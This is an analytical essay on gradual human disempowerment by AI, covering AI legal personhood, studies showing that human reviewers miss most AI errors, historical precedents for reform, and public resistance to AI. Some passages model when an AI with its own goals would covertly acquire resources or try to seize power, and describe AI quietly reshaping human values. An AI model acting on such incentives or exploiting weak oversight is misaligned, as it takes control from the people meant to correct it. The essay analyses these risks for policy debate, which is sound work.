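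Tracing the owner doesn't guarantee compensation. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally risk only what they have invested. If someone put $10,000 into an A-corp with no other assets and it caused $1 million of damage, the victims might recover only 1% of their losses, unless a court found grounds to reach the owner's own money, for example because the company was badly underfunded. Arbel and colleagues would accept stricter liability if experience showed a need for it. But they doubt that punishing owners can ever be enough, because people delegate to AI so that they don't have to supervise every step. They also want the AI managers to risk losing the company's money and computing power.

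They also answer the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment, arguing that this depends on the alternative. The income from automation has to go somewhere, and without A-corps a few AI companies may collect it. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the money. Voters could bar A-corps from critical sectors, or let them grow only if they had a good record.

This answer is reasonable on inequality but weak on power, because it assumes that voters could still control an economy in which AI managed much of the wealth, which proponents of gradual disempowerment doubt. An A-corp would also meet every formal requirement for a human principal while leaving that person nothing to decide.

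### How often do overseers catch mistakes?

Human review protects people only if the reviewers notice errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest experiment on this, by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to standard categories, with suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, twelve were wrong.

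| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | AI error rate above which their final say helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% |

The last column follows from the other two. Let *a* be a reader's accuracy when the suggestion is right, *b* her accuracy when it is wrong, and *e* the share of suggestions that are wrong. Her final say adds errors at a rate of (1 − e)(1 − a), by overruling good suggestions, and removes them at a rate of e × b. It therefore helps only if

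e > (1 − a) / (1 − a + b).

Leaving the decision to a very experienced reader produces fewer errors than accepting every AI suggestion only if the AI is wrong more than 28% of the time, or 0.177 / (0.177 + 0.455). If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, a hospital that accepted every suggestion would make 5 errors per 100 scans, and one that left the decision to her would make about 20.

These thresholds are rough. The AI was simulated, and the readers might have overruled it less often if it had a long record of good results. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists with a real AI system found more cancers than radiologists without one. Still, the experiment suggests that reviewers may miss most of a system's errors and also make its results worse, which would give hospitals a respectable reason to ask for the rule's repeal.

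Explaining the AI's reasoning doesn't reliably solve this. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. It also describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, in which right advice greatly improved their accuracy but wrong advice lowered it below what they achieved without help.

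Software engineers have a similar problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI coding agent. They were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of what might have gone wrong. This matters for many AI agents, since 74% of the 86 systems in a separate survey relied mainly on human evaluation.

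The skeptics have better evidence from recruiting. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) scored shortlists on fairness between men and women, with higher scores being fairer. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699 on their own and 0.791 after recruiters chose among them. Recruiters who searched without any recommendations scored 0.813. Human oversight therefore removed most of the unfairness that the AI had added. Oversight may have worked better here because a recruiter has to choose among candidates and can't simply click "approve".

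*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the trade-offs between three kinds of oversight. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, which gives the most control until there are so many decisions that the person approves them without really checking. A person "on the loop" watches for exceptions, but people are bad at staying vigilant. A person "over the loop" sets the goals and reviews overall results, so discovers harm to individuals late. The book recommends individual approval only for high-stakes decisions, which should work as long as there are few of them.

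*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) revives an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises, so she is least prepared when she has to step in. The paper also describes "approval fatigue", in which users faced with constant requests stop reading them. It recommends rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate pauses. These measures are sensible, but each makes the AI slower or more expensive to use, which puts those who adopt them at a competitive disadvantage.

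Most experiments on human oversight use artificial tasks, and researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in real workplaces, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Employers could fill part of this gap by slipping known errors into the cases their reviewers check and counting how many the reviewers stop.

### Can a title outlast the power behind it?

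The deeper worry is that reviewers who could notice an error would approve it anyway. Kulveit illustrates this kind of nominal authority with taxes collected in the British king's name. The king must also give his assent before a bill becomes law, but no monarch has refused it since Queen Anne in 1708. A king who refused today would probably lose that power within weeks.

The commenter who objected that kings lost power openly was thinking of more than Charles I and James II. The American colonies broke away by war, and the French executed Louis XVI after he resisted their assembly. In this account, only after these events did later British kings give up their remaining power when Parliament asked. By this analogy, AI systems would take some countries by force and the others would surrender, which is much closer to an ordinary AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

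Both accounts fit part of the record. Conflict decided who ruled England, and the monarch's formal powers then lapsed through disuse over the following centuries. Skeptics can take from this that people with power notice a challenge and fight it. But Parliament was a rival that made demands, so the kings knew whom to fight. A minister whose staff have come to depend on an AI system faces no such rival. She can overrule the system on any given day, but each time she has a good reason not to, because it is usually right and none of her remaining staff could do the work instead.

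Another commenter pointed out that medieval kings were never as powerful as their titles implied, because they depended on the nobles. Ministers, too, have always relied on officials who know more than they do. The loss of alternatives would be new. A minister who distrusts her officials can appoint others or ask a university, but if every source of advice uses much the same AI, a second opinion would add little.

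### Would people be safer if AI had rights?

Some lawyers and philosophers think that denying AI all rights is itself dangerous. Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI with goals of its own will look for resources even if the law doesn't let it have any, and will then have to acquire them in secret. If it could hold resources legally, it would have something to lose, and courts could confiscate them. Other A-corps that profit from trade would also have a reason to help stop one that turned on people.

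The logic is easy to put in numbers. Suppose an AI could expect a value of V from obeying the law, or could try to seize something worth G with a chance p of success, and would lose everything if it failed. Seizure pays if

p × G > V.

If V is zero, any chance of success is worth taking. If G is 100 and V is 20, the AI needs a chance above 20%.

The same inequality shows the proposal's weakness. As AI systems become more capable, p rises, and V must rise with it to keep deterring them. At a 60% chance of success, the AI would need to expect more than 60 from behaving well. People would protect themselves from a sudden takeover by handing over a growing share of resources, which is a form of gradual disempowerment. The trade may still be worthwhile if takeover is the more likely disaster, as Davidson believes.

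A-corps might not even provide the deterrent. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a human owner whose AI had different goals could take all the profits as dividends and close the company. The AI would then have little reason to pursue its goals lawfully. They suggest that some owners would let a successful AI use part of the company's assets for its own purposes, as a kind of salary. The safety benefit therefore depends on humans giving up some of what they own. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* recognises that personhood could encourage AI to behave safely or help it accumulate power, and advises legislators not to commit themselves yet.

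### What ownership and liability secure

Denying AI systems legal personhood does prevent them from owning property. Any asset an AI manages belongs to someone else, who can sell it or switch it off, and the AI has no claim of its own against a government that taxes it or shuts it down. This makes mistakes easier to correct, provided that someone with the authority still wants to correct them and can do without the system.

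Denying AI legal personhood also leaves a human or a company to sue, which gives owners a reason to be careful. But that reason preserves human review only where the review saves the owner more than it costs. Suppose an AI makes one error in 1,000 decisions and each error costs its owner $5,000 in damages, or $5 per decision on average. A reviewer who catches 20% of errors saves the owner $1 per decision, and one who catches 45% saves $2.25. If a review costs $2, the owner will pay for the second reviewer but not the first. If the AI improves to one error in 5,000 decisions, average damages fall to $1 per decision, so even a reviewer who catches every error saves less than the $2 the review costs.

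Liability alone would therefore keep people involved mainly while AI was still unreliable. A legislature could require a human reviewer even after that, and the requirement might be worthwhile if it kept people able to do the work. But the reviewer would spend her days approving decisions that were nearly all correct, and people find it hardest to keep checking when errors are rare.

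## Have institutions adapted before, and does the record carry over?

Weak rules can get stronger. Britain's 1833 Factory Act left four inspectors to police 4,000 mills, and owners widely evaded it, according to UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act*. Parliament later made employers fence off dangerous machinery, in 1844, and granted women and teenagers the ten-hour day that campaigners had long demanded, in 1847, though UK Parliament notes that further Acts had to follow.

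Skeptics can hope that rules keeping a person in charge of AI will improve in the same way. More broadly, they can use history to deny premise 4, that explicit control cannot make up for lost leverage. Industrialisation upended how most British people lived and worked, and within about 150 years they had much higher wages, the vote, safer workplaces, free schools and state pensions. Other rich countries made similar gains, mostly without a revolution.

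### Britain from 1780 to 1900

The best-known account of how long workers waited is *Engels' pause* (2009), by the economic historian Robert Allen. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% but real wages by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Over the 120 years, output per worker therefore grew about 2.8-fold and real wages about 2.5-fold, but almost all of the wage gain came after 1840. Allen named the pause after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, around the time the pause was ending.

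| Period | Output per worker, growth a year | Real wages, growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

In Allen's explanation, the new machines made capital scarce and therefore very profitable. The rate of profit rose from about 10% to more than 20%, and owners reinvested much of the profit. By the middle of the century they had built enough mills and railways for wages to keep up with output.

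Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, recalculated the comparison with newer data. He estimates that output per worker had risen by about 38% by 1840. He also finds that labour's share of national income rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, whereas in Allen's figures it fell to around half. Profits grew, but at the expense of landowners' rents.

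Crafts keeps Allen's figures for what wages could buy, so the two agree that living standards lagged behind output. They differ over labour's share of income because the things British workers made became cheaper relative to the things they bought. If a weaver's wage and the price of bread stay the same while the price of cloth halves, her wage is worth twice as much cloth but buys no more bread. Crafts's method is right for measuring shares of income, and Allen didn't have the price data for it in 2009.

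If Crafts is right, neither proponents nor skeptics can cite the Industrial Revolution as a time when machines took income from workers for decades, whether to warn that it could happen again or to show that society can recover. Crafts thinks economists must look elsewhere for such an example. He puts more weight on slow productivity growth and on rapid population growth, which by earlier standards should have cut wages by about 25%. That is not very reassuring, since AGI would expand the labour supply far faster than population growth did in Britain.

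In a later, longer history, *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, Allen (2021) argues that average wages fall behind output whenever one economic system replaces another. This happened when factories replaced cottage workshops, and he thinks it has been happening again since the 1970s, as services replace manufacturing. On this reading, after wages caught up in the 1800s, they kept pace with output for about a century, and the second lag had not ended when he wrote.

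### How long did the reforms take?

| Reform | Early step | Later step |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on factory work | 1833: first inspectors | 1847: ten-hour day for women and teenagers |
| Votes for men | 1832: about 17% of men | 1884: 55–60% of men; 1918: all men |
| Schooling | 1833: two hours a day for factory children under 13 | 1880: compulsory for young children in England and Wales |
| Social insurance | 1908: old-age pensions | 1911: sickness insurance for most manual workers |

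A mill worker who was 20 in 1800 would have been 50 before real wages began to grow. He would have been 67 when Parliament passed the ten-hour day, and 87 when the Reform Act of 1867 gave the vote to many working men in towns.

Wages therefore began to rise well before most workers could vote. Spychal (2026), in *How many people could vote in the UK*, calculates that at most 16.6% of men were on the electoral register in 1847, and probably nearer 15%, because some were registered in more than one place. Voters did bring about large changes later. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, according to Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*. But this order of events supports the proponents more than the skeptics, because workers became more valuable to employers before they gained much formal power.

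### Because people were needed?

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) argues that elites supported public schools and health care partly because they couldn't produce anything without capable workers. Armies needed people too. *Democratizing from Within* (Basu, Boix and colleagues, 2022) uses parliamentary votes from 1830 to 1918 to estimate what share of men each British MP wanted to have the vote. The First World War seems to have persuaded most of the remaining opponents, mainly Conservatives, to accept votes for all men. The paper suggests that the war had made the consequences of excluding people worse.

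AI and robots that could do the work and the fighting would remove this reason. But being needed was never enough by itself to win reforms. Plantation owners needed slaves, and Carvalho points out that feudal lords needed the peasants they forced to work. Mill owners needed children, which is why they opposed shorter hours for them. Being needed gives people leverage only if they can refuse to cooperate, so workers' freedom to organise, quit and protest must also have contributed to the reforms.

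### Because elites feared revolt?

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that rich elites let poor people vote, knowing that the poor would use the vote to tax them, because the elites had to make a promise people could believe. Suppose the poor can threaten a revolution only in some years. The rich can offer them money in those years, but everyone knows the payments will stop once the danger has passed. With the vote, the poor can keep taxing the rich in quiet years too.

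Let q be the chance that any given year is dangerous, and β the weight people give to next year compared with this one. Rearranging the model's equations shows that, starting in a dangerous year, the most the elite can offer without sharing power is worth this fraction of what the poor would gain from taxing the rich in a democracy:

1 − β(1 − q).

If β is 0.95 and one year in ten is dangerous, the fraction is 14.5%, and the poor may prefer to revolt unless they get the vote. If four years in five are dangerous, the fraction rises to 81%, because the rich will have to keep paying. A strong labour movement may therefore win welfare instead of votes. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party and built a welfare state before it became a democracy.

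The British record partly supports this theory. The prime minister, Earl Grey, introduced his plans in November 1830, during a wave of rural riots, and said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". His reform bill survived its first big vote in the Commons by 302 to 301. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, compared how MPs from different areas voted. They found that petitions and peaceful meetings influenced MPs more than violence did. Urban unrest had some effect and rural riots had none, while some MPs expected to gain from the bill.

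Fear of revolution may have led to reform more through the voters. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) finds that in the election after the riots, places near them were more likely to elect MPs who supported reform. *Workers of the World, Unite!*, which covers European countries from 1820 to 1938, measures the threat by revolutions in neighbouring countries and finds strong support for the theory.

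But protest often failed. Basu and colleagues point out that hundreds of thousands of people signed the Chartists' petitions for a wider vote in the 1840s and got nothing. They also say the 1884 reform passed without much popular pressure, although Acemoglu and Robinson cite historians who disagree. Basu and colleagues put more weight on falling inequality, since MPs from very unequal constituencies wanted to enfranchise about 10 percentage points fewer men than MPs from very equal ones.

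Acemoglu and Robinson argue that inequality pushes the elite towards reform by making revolt more attractive, while Basu and colleagues argue that it discourages the elite from sharing power because they have more to lose. AI could widen the gap between rich and poor while reducing the danger of revolt, a combination that is bad under both theories. Carvalho expects AI surveillance, and later robots, to help governments suppress dissent, and cites research showing that local governments in China buy facial-recognition systems after unrest. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an elite that never faces a serious threat of revolt offers the poor neither money nor the vote.

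### Because people changed their minds?

Explanations of past reform that rely on ideas and organisation help skeptics most, because they don't require anyone to need workers or fear them. Children in the mills couldn't vote and posed no threat to the government, but the campaign behind the 1833 Factory Act drew on the movement against slavery, and some mill owners joined it.

Women's suffrage is an even better example. Acemoglu and Robinson, who explain most reforms by fear of revolution, accept that British women got the vote mainly because attitudes had changed. The suffragettes bombed railway stations and cut telegraph lines, but they didn't seriously threaten a revolution.

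Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that ideas explain why poor men got the vote. Educated Europeans could read Rousseau and Thomas Paine by the early 1800s, yet Germany and Sweden became democracies much later than Britain and France. They suggest that women's suffrage was different because it didn't threaten to move much money from rich to poor. Moral arguments may therefore succeed more easily when those in power have little to lose. In a very rich AI economy, keeping everyone comfortable would be cheap, but the machines' owners could lose far more by letting everyone decide what the machines are used for. This precedent therefore supports hopes for people's income more than hopes for their influence.

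Elites might also share power because they benefit from it. *Why did the elites extend the suffrage?* argues that a wider electorate makes politicians compete by offering programmes that help many people instead of favours for a few, and that most of the elite may prefer this. That motive could survive automation as long as the rich use the same public services as everyone else. Carvalho imagines, as a deliberate worst case, that they won't. A family with enough robots could grow its own food and make its own clothes behind its own walls, leaving the state no sales to tax. He doubts that a moral commitment to equality would last long among people with so little contact with everyone else.

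### The intelligence curse

In April 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine gave the name "intelligence curse" to the proponents' fear that institutions will neglect people they no longer need. They argue that once AI supplied the revenue, investing in people would no longer be profitable. Parents might still want human teachers, but the state would have less reason to pay for them.

The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have worse governments. Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil in this respect, because it won't run out and can also replace the soldiers and officials whom oil states still employ. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

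Oil states differ too much for the incentive alone to explain how they treat their citizens. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts from natural resources per person, and each had the same autocrat for decades. Yet child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, and only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt. Rulers who faced a credible threat, as Oman's did, bought loyalty with public services, while those who felt safe kept the money. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can stop being generous once he has better means of repression. That is a fair worry, but it means that the oil states show the effects of rulers' fear of revolt as much as the effects of revenue.

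Researchers also disagree about whether resources cause bad government. Many studies measured dependence on oil by its share of the economy, which can rise because the rest of the economy has collapsed. For example, if a war or a corrupt government cuts a country's other income from $90 billion to $30 billion while oil still brings in $10 billion, oil's share rises from 10% to 25%. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo avoided some of the problems with such studies by comparing countries with their own past, in some cases back to 1800. They found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make countries less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied that the harm began only around the 1970s, when governments took over the oil profits that had gone to foreign companies. If they are right, the harm depends on whether rulers receive the money, which is at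 least consistent with the intelligence curse.

### What can Norway show?

When Norway found oil in the late 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. It put the profits into a fund that was worth over $1.7 trillion by early 2025, more than $300,000 for each citizen. A study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

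This is the skeptics' best evidence in this part of the debate. The order of events seems to matter a great deal, and rich democracies would meet advanced AI in Norway's position, with their institutions already in place. Their citizens would have to keep rights they already hold, which should be easier than winning them from people who hold all the power, as British workers did over a century.

Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that nobody can take the vote away once it has been granted. They defend this by arguing that people are hard to exclude once they have the vote and parties to represent them. The assumption didn't hold in France, where a revolution brought votes for all men in the late 1840s. In 1850, after the revolution was over, new restrictions took the vote from 2.8 million of them, and a coup followed a year later. But that democracy was only about two years old, while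 Norway's was over sixty when the oil arrived. A government today might also be able to ignore its voters without disenfranchising them, if elections no longer had much effect on what AI-run ministries and companies did.

The comparison with Norway breaks down because oil brings in money but can't draft a law, police a street or write a newspaper. Norwegians still did that work and could have refused to. Oil also provides only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue, so the government still depends heavily on people who work and pay taxes. Norway is therefore evidence that good institutions can handle a huge windfall while the state still needs its citizens, but no country has yet tested whether those institutions would hold up if the state no longer needed its citizens.

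## Can public resistance slow the hand-over to AI?

Citizens can strike, sue, protest and vote without waiting for institutions to protect them, and some skeptics expect them to do so long before AI has replaced them. Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, published the fullest version of this argument in August 2026. He objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. He also notes that Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt only briefly and assume that security forces equipped with AI would prevent it.

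### Brakes and disorder

Jedlička describes several social mechanisms that the scenarios leave out. He doesn't sort them by direction, but they point different ways.

| Mechanism | How it works | Likely effect on delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | People act on what they believe AI is doing, as depositors do in a bank run | Either: fear can produce limits, or make firms automate sooner |
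| Mobilisation | People who lose jobs or autonomy organise against AI | Slower, if they win |
| Counter-mobilisation | People whose living depends on AI organise to defend it | Faster, or open conflict |
| Lock-in | Early choices become expensive to reverse, as with railway gauges | Preserves early limits or early dependence |
| Differences between countries | Europe, America and China adopt AI under different rules | Slower in some places |
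| Attachment | People grow fond of AI companions and carers | Faster |
| Reactance | People fight back when something threatens a freedom they value | Slower, or disorder |

Only mobilisation and reactance could straightforwardly slow the hand-over, and whether they do depends on who wins. His main historical example is the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and he concedes that such revolts often had only a short-lived direct effect. He thinks today's threatened workers may do better because many are skilled professionals who can organise. But he accepts that a government might crush a revolt and entrench the existing order for decades, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out.

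His paper therefore gives a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would happen smoothly, but a weak reason to expect people to keep their influence. A country could go through years of strikes and riots and still hand most of its work to AI.

His more useful idea is the "social singularity", the point at which people's expectations of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development before it arrives. If that happens, people could react before they suffer most of the harm. There are already signs of this. In the summer of 2026, 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). But in Jeffrey Dixon's small survey that summer, only about 3% of workers had lost a job to AI.

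### How much do voters care?

Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The percentage who are more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026, but nearly all of the increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Large improvements in AI since then have hardly changed the overall figure, though they may have changed who is concerned. Concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%.

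Most Americans want AI to slow down. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of adults said development was too fast, as did 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. A separate poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

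A majority can usually get a law passed if it cares a great deal, but polls seem to conflict on how much voters care about AI. Before the November midterm elections, fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the issue that mattered most to their vote (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). Yet 56% called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in an exit poll cited in *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026). The first poll let people name any issue, while the second asked about AI directly. People readily agree that something matters when a pollster brings it up, so the first poll is the better guide to what would make them switch parties. A small group of single-issue voters can still swing a close race, as Hashim and colleagues point out about abortion and gun safety. Voters also lack an obvious party to support, since 39%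 of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI well.

Proponents of gradual disempowerment can reply that people keep adopting the technology they complain about. The Next Web (2026) reports that 21% of American workers now use AI in their jobs by Pew's count, up from 16% in 2024, and that far more workers are worried than hopeful about where this leads. An accountant who refuses to use AI falls behind her colleagues without changing the labour market, so she may sensibly use it at work and vote to restrict it. Disapproval therefore slows delegation only when people act together, through a union, an election or a court.

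### Stopping the buildings

Americans have acted together most successfully against data centres. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) uses a stricter count that leaves out delays. It reports that community opposition ended 16 projects worth an estimated $64 billion in the third quarter, up from 7 a year earlier. Local governments formally refused 7 of the 16 and stopped 4 more with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other 5.

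In July, New York became the first state to halt construction of large data centres, for up to a year. Legislators in 14 other states had considered bans or delays by then, but six of the bills failed and a governor vetoed another, according to S&P Global (2026). In November, voters chose restriction in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Several Ohio towns approved outright bans, and others banned sites that use more than 25 megawatts.

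Yet data center construction continues at a record pace. In the main North American markets, the capacity under construction rose by 24.8% in a year to 7,481 megawatts in the first half of 2026, and customers had already leased 80.4% of it, according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis checked more than 300 local moratoria project by project and expected them to delay only three projects, which make up about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in the affected areas, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Most moratoria did not apply to the projects' sites, permits or timing. The audit left out a pause in Texas and came before the midterms, after which Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American capacity.

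Most of this opposition concerns electricity bills, water, noise and farmland. It controls where companies build, and a company that loses in one county can try another. But if enough places refuse, compute becomes scarcer and more expensive everywhere, which would raise the ceiling on pay for people in the letter-writer's position.

A shortage of data centres would protect some jobs from AI but not others. Suppose AI does a task for $1 that a clerk does for $30. If the shortage tripled the price of compute, AI would cost $3 and the employer would still choose it. The higher price would save jobs only where AI had cost more than a third as much as a person. A town's ban on data centres also doesn't limit how much its own council, hospital or bank delegates to AI running elsewhere.

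### What would the new Congress limit?

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November by wide margins. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thinks that AI did not decide most people's votes, but that those votes have made strong AI laws much more likely. So far, the winners have mostly made demands about money and the location of data centres. In Texas, Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centres that costs the state a projected $3.3 billion. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, Ruddock (2026) reports that Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions.

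Hashim expects Congress to pass tough safety standards early in 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. President Trump would have to sign them. Irwin, Hashim and Ford expect the Democrats to divide under pressure to produce results (*Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, 2026). California has proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). These measures could prevent a disaster with a dangerous model, but they would do little to stop a ministry from replacing its staff with an approved model.

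The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. If it worked, it would undermine premise 1, because AI would stop getting better at the jobs people still do. But companies could spend years finding new uses for their existing models, unless the list of traits covers those models too. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the list does cover them and that the bill would criminalise today's AI. A bill that broad would limit delegation directly, so it would face the strongest opposition.

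Public Citizen and other nonprofits pursued a similar aim by suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division on November 12. They asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the dangers of AI. A lawsuit doesn't need a majority in Congress, but a judge may hesitate to stop an entire technology using laws meant to protect customers and competitors.

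Narrower lawsuits face fewer obstacles. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, following a model from an earlier case against Meta, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Winning might make chatbots much safer for teenagers without changing how employers use AI. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), which examines how people challenge AI systems and how institutions respond, finds that success is often partial, reversible or limited in scope.

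### Contracts that keep people at work

Unions have come closest to limiting delegation itself. Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. The contract they won mostly protects writers' pay. Under it, AI output doesn't count as a script or as source material, so studios can't use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and they can't force a writer to use AI.

American dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts closed their ports for three days in October 2024, and their contract, which runs until 2030, keeps a ban on fully automated terminals. Ports may bring in partly automated machinery, with job guarantees. The machines are mainly cranes and vehicles, not language models, but the ban still supports the skeptical argument because it stops employers from replacing people even where doing so would be profitable.

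Both unions won because their employers could not easily do without them. Few office workers threatened by AI are in that position, and many don't belong to a union. A contract also binds only the companies that sign it. A studio with no unionised writers, or a port in another country, can automate as it likes.

### Three technologies that publics restrained

In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against opening a nuclear power station that their government had already built, and it never ran. A county on Long Island refused to take part in evacuation planning for the Shoreham plant, which closed in 1989 without ever operating commercially, at a cost of about $6 billion. Germany shut its last reactors in 2023. Nuclear plants are easy to stop because each needs a site, a licence and decades of political support, and opponents have to win only once. Countries that gave up nuclear power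 could also burn coal and gas or buy electricity from their neighbours. High costs and weaker demand for electricity also held back nuclear power, especially in America. American restraint on nuclear power has since weakened, and in 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power from a reactor that its owner planned to restart at Three Mile Island, the site of the country's worst nuclear accident.

Europeans were similarly hostile to genetically modified crops. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004, and since 2015 it has let national governments ban their cultivation, which more than half have done. Public opposition kept modified crops out of the fields and off most supermarket labels, but European farmers still feed their animals tens of millions of tonnes of imported soya a year, most of it modified. Local bans on data centres could end the same way, with towns depending entirely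 on servers hosted elsewhere.

Public resistance has succeeded most completely against human cloning. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned reproductive cloning, and nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. Revulsion was nearly universal, but restraint was also easy. Dolly was the only success in 277 attempts, so trying to clone a child would have been reckless. Few people wanted a clone, and a country that banned cloning gave up no advantage to countries that allowed it.

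AI resembles cloning least, because using it is profitable, an employer can start without asking anyone's permission, and each use looks much like ordinary office software. Nuclear power is the better precedent. Like AI, it needs large, visible buildings, and its opponents had an alternative to offer. Opponents of AI can offer human workers as the alternative, but only while enough people can still do the work.

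### If one country holds back

President Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would gain. In September he wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Proponents of gradual disempowerment make much the same point in premise 2, which includes competition between countries, though they are less enthusiastic about that competition.

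The argument is strong for armies and for industries that export. A country whose engineers work without AI could lose its car industry to one whose engineers use it. The argument is much weaker for courts, schools, care homes and local government, which don't compete with foreign ones. A country that kept human judges would pay more for its courts, but people couldn't take a dispute over a garden wall to a foreign court instead. Voters could therefore protect many of the roles that matter for political power, if the rest of the economy were rich enough to pay for them. Jedlička expects countries to diverge in this way, and thinks Europe's tradition of regulation and workers' rights may help it absorb the shock.

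### Can the industry buy or shape opinion?

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from automation to spend the proceeds on politics. Leading the Future, a campaign group launched in 2025 with more than $100 million in backing, set out to do this in the midterms. By mid-October it had spent $28.4 million, including $8.2 million against Alex Bores in New York, according to Hashim and Irwin. Bores lost, but the man who beat him then endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The group reported no new donations in its last quarter before the vote, and rival groups that favour safety rules outspent it in some races.

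This is good evidence that money alone can't buy AI policy while the public is hostile. It is less reassuring that some of the opposition came from within the AI industry. Anthropic backs one of the rival groups, and employees of AI companies gave money to the safety side. OpenAI staff also helped get the company's president, Greg Brockman, to withdraw a $25 million donation to Leading the Future. They had this leverage because the company needs their coding and research, much of which AI is already taking over.

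AI might also weaken opposition by changing what people want. Culture forms people's preferences, as Kulveit told Davidson, and *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this makes cultural change "self-concealing". People can recognise economic and political losses, but if AI gradually shifts their values, they may never feel they have lost anything. Boycotts, elections and public consultations would then fail, because they all depend on people objecting.

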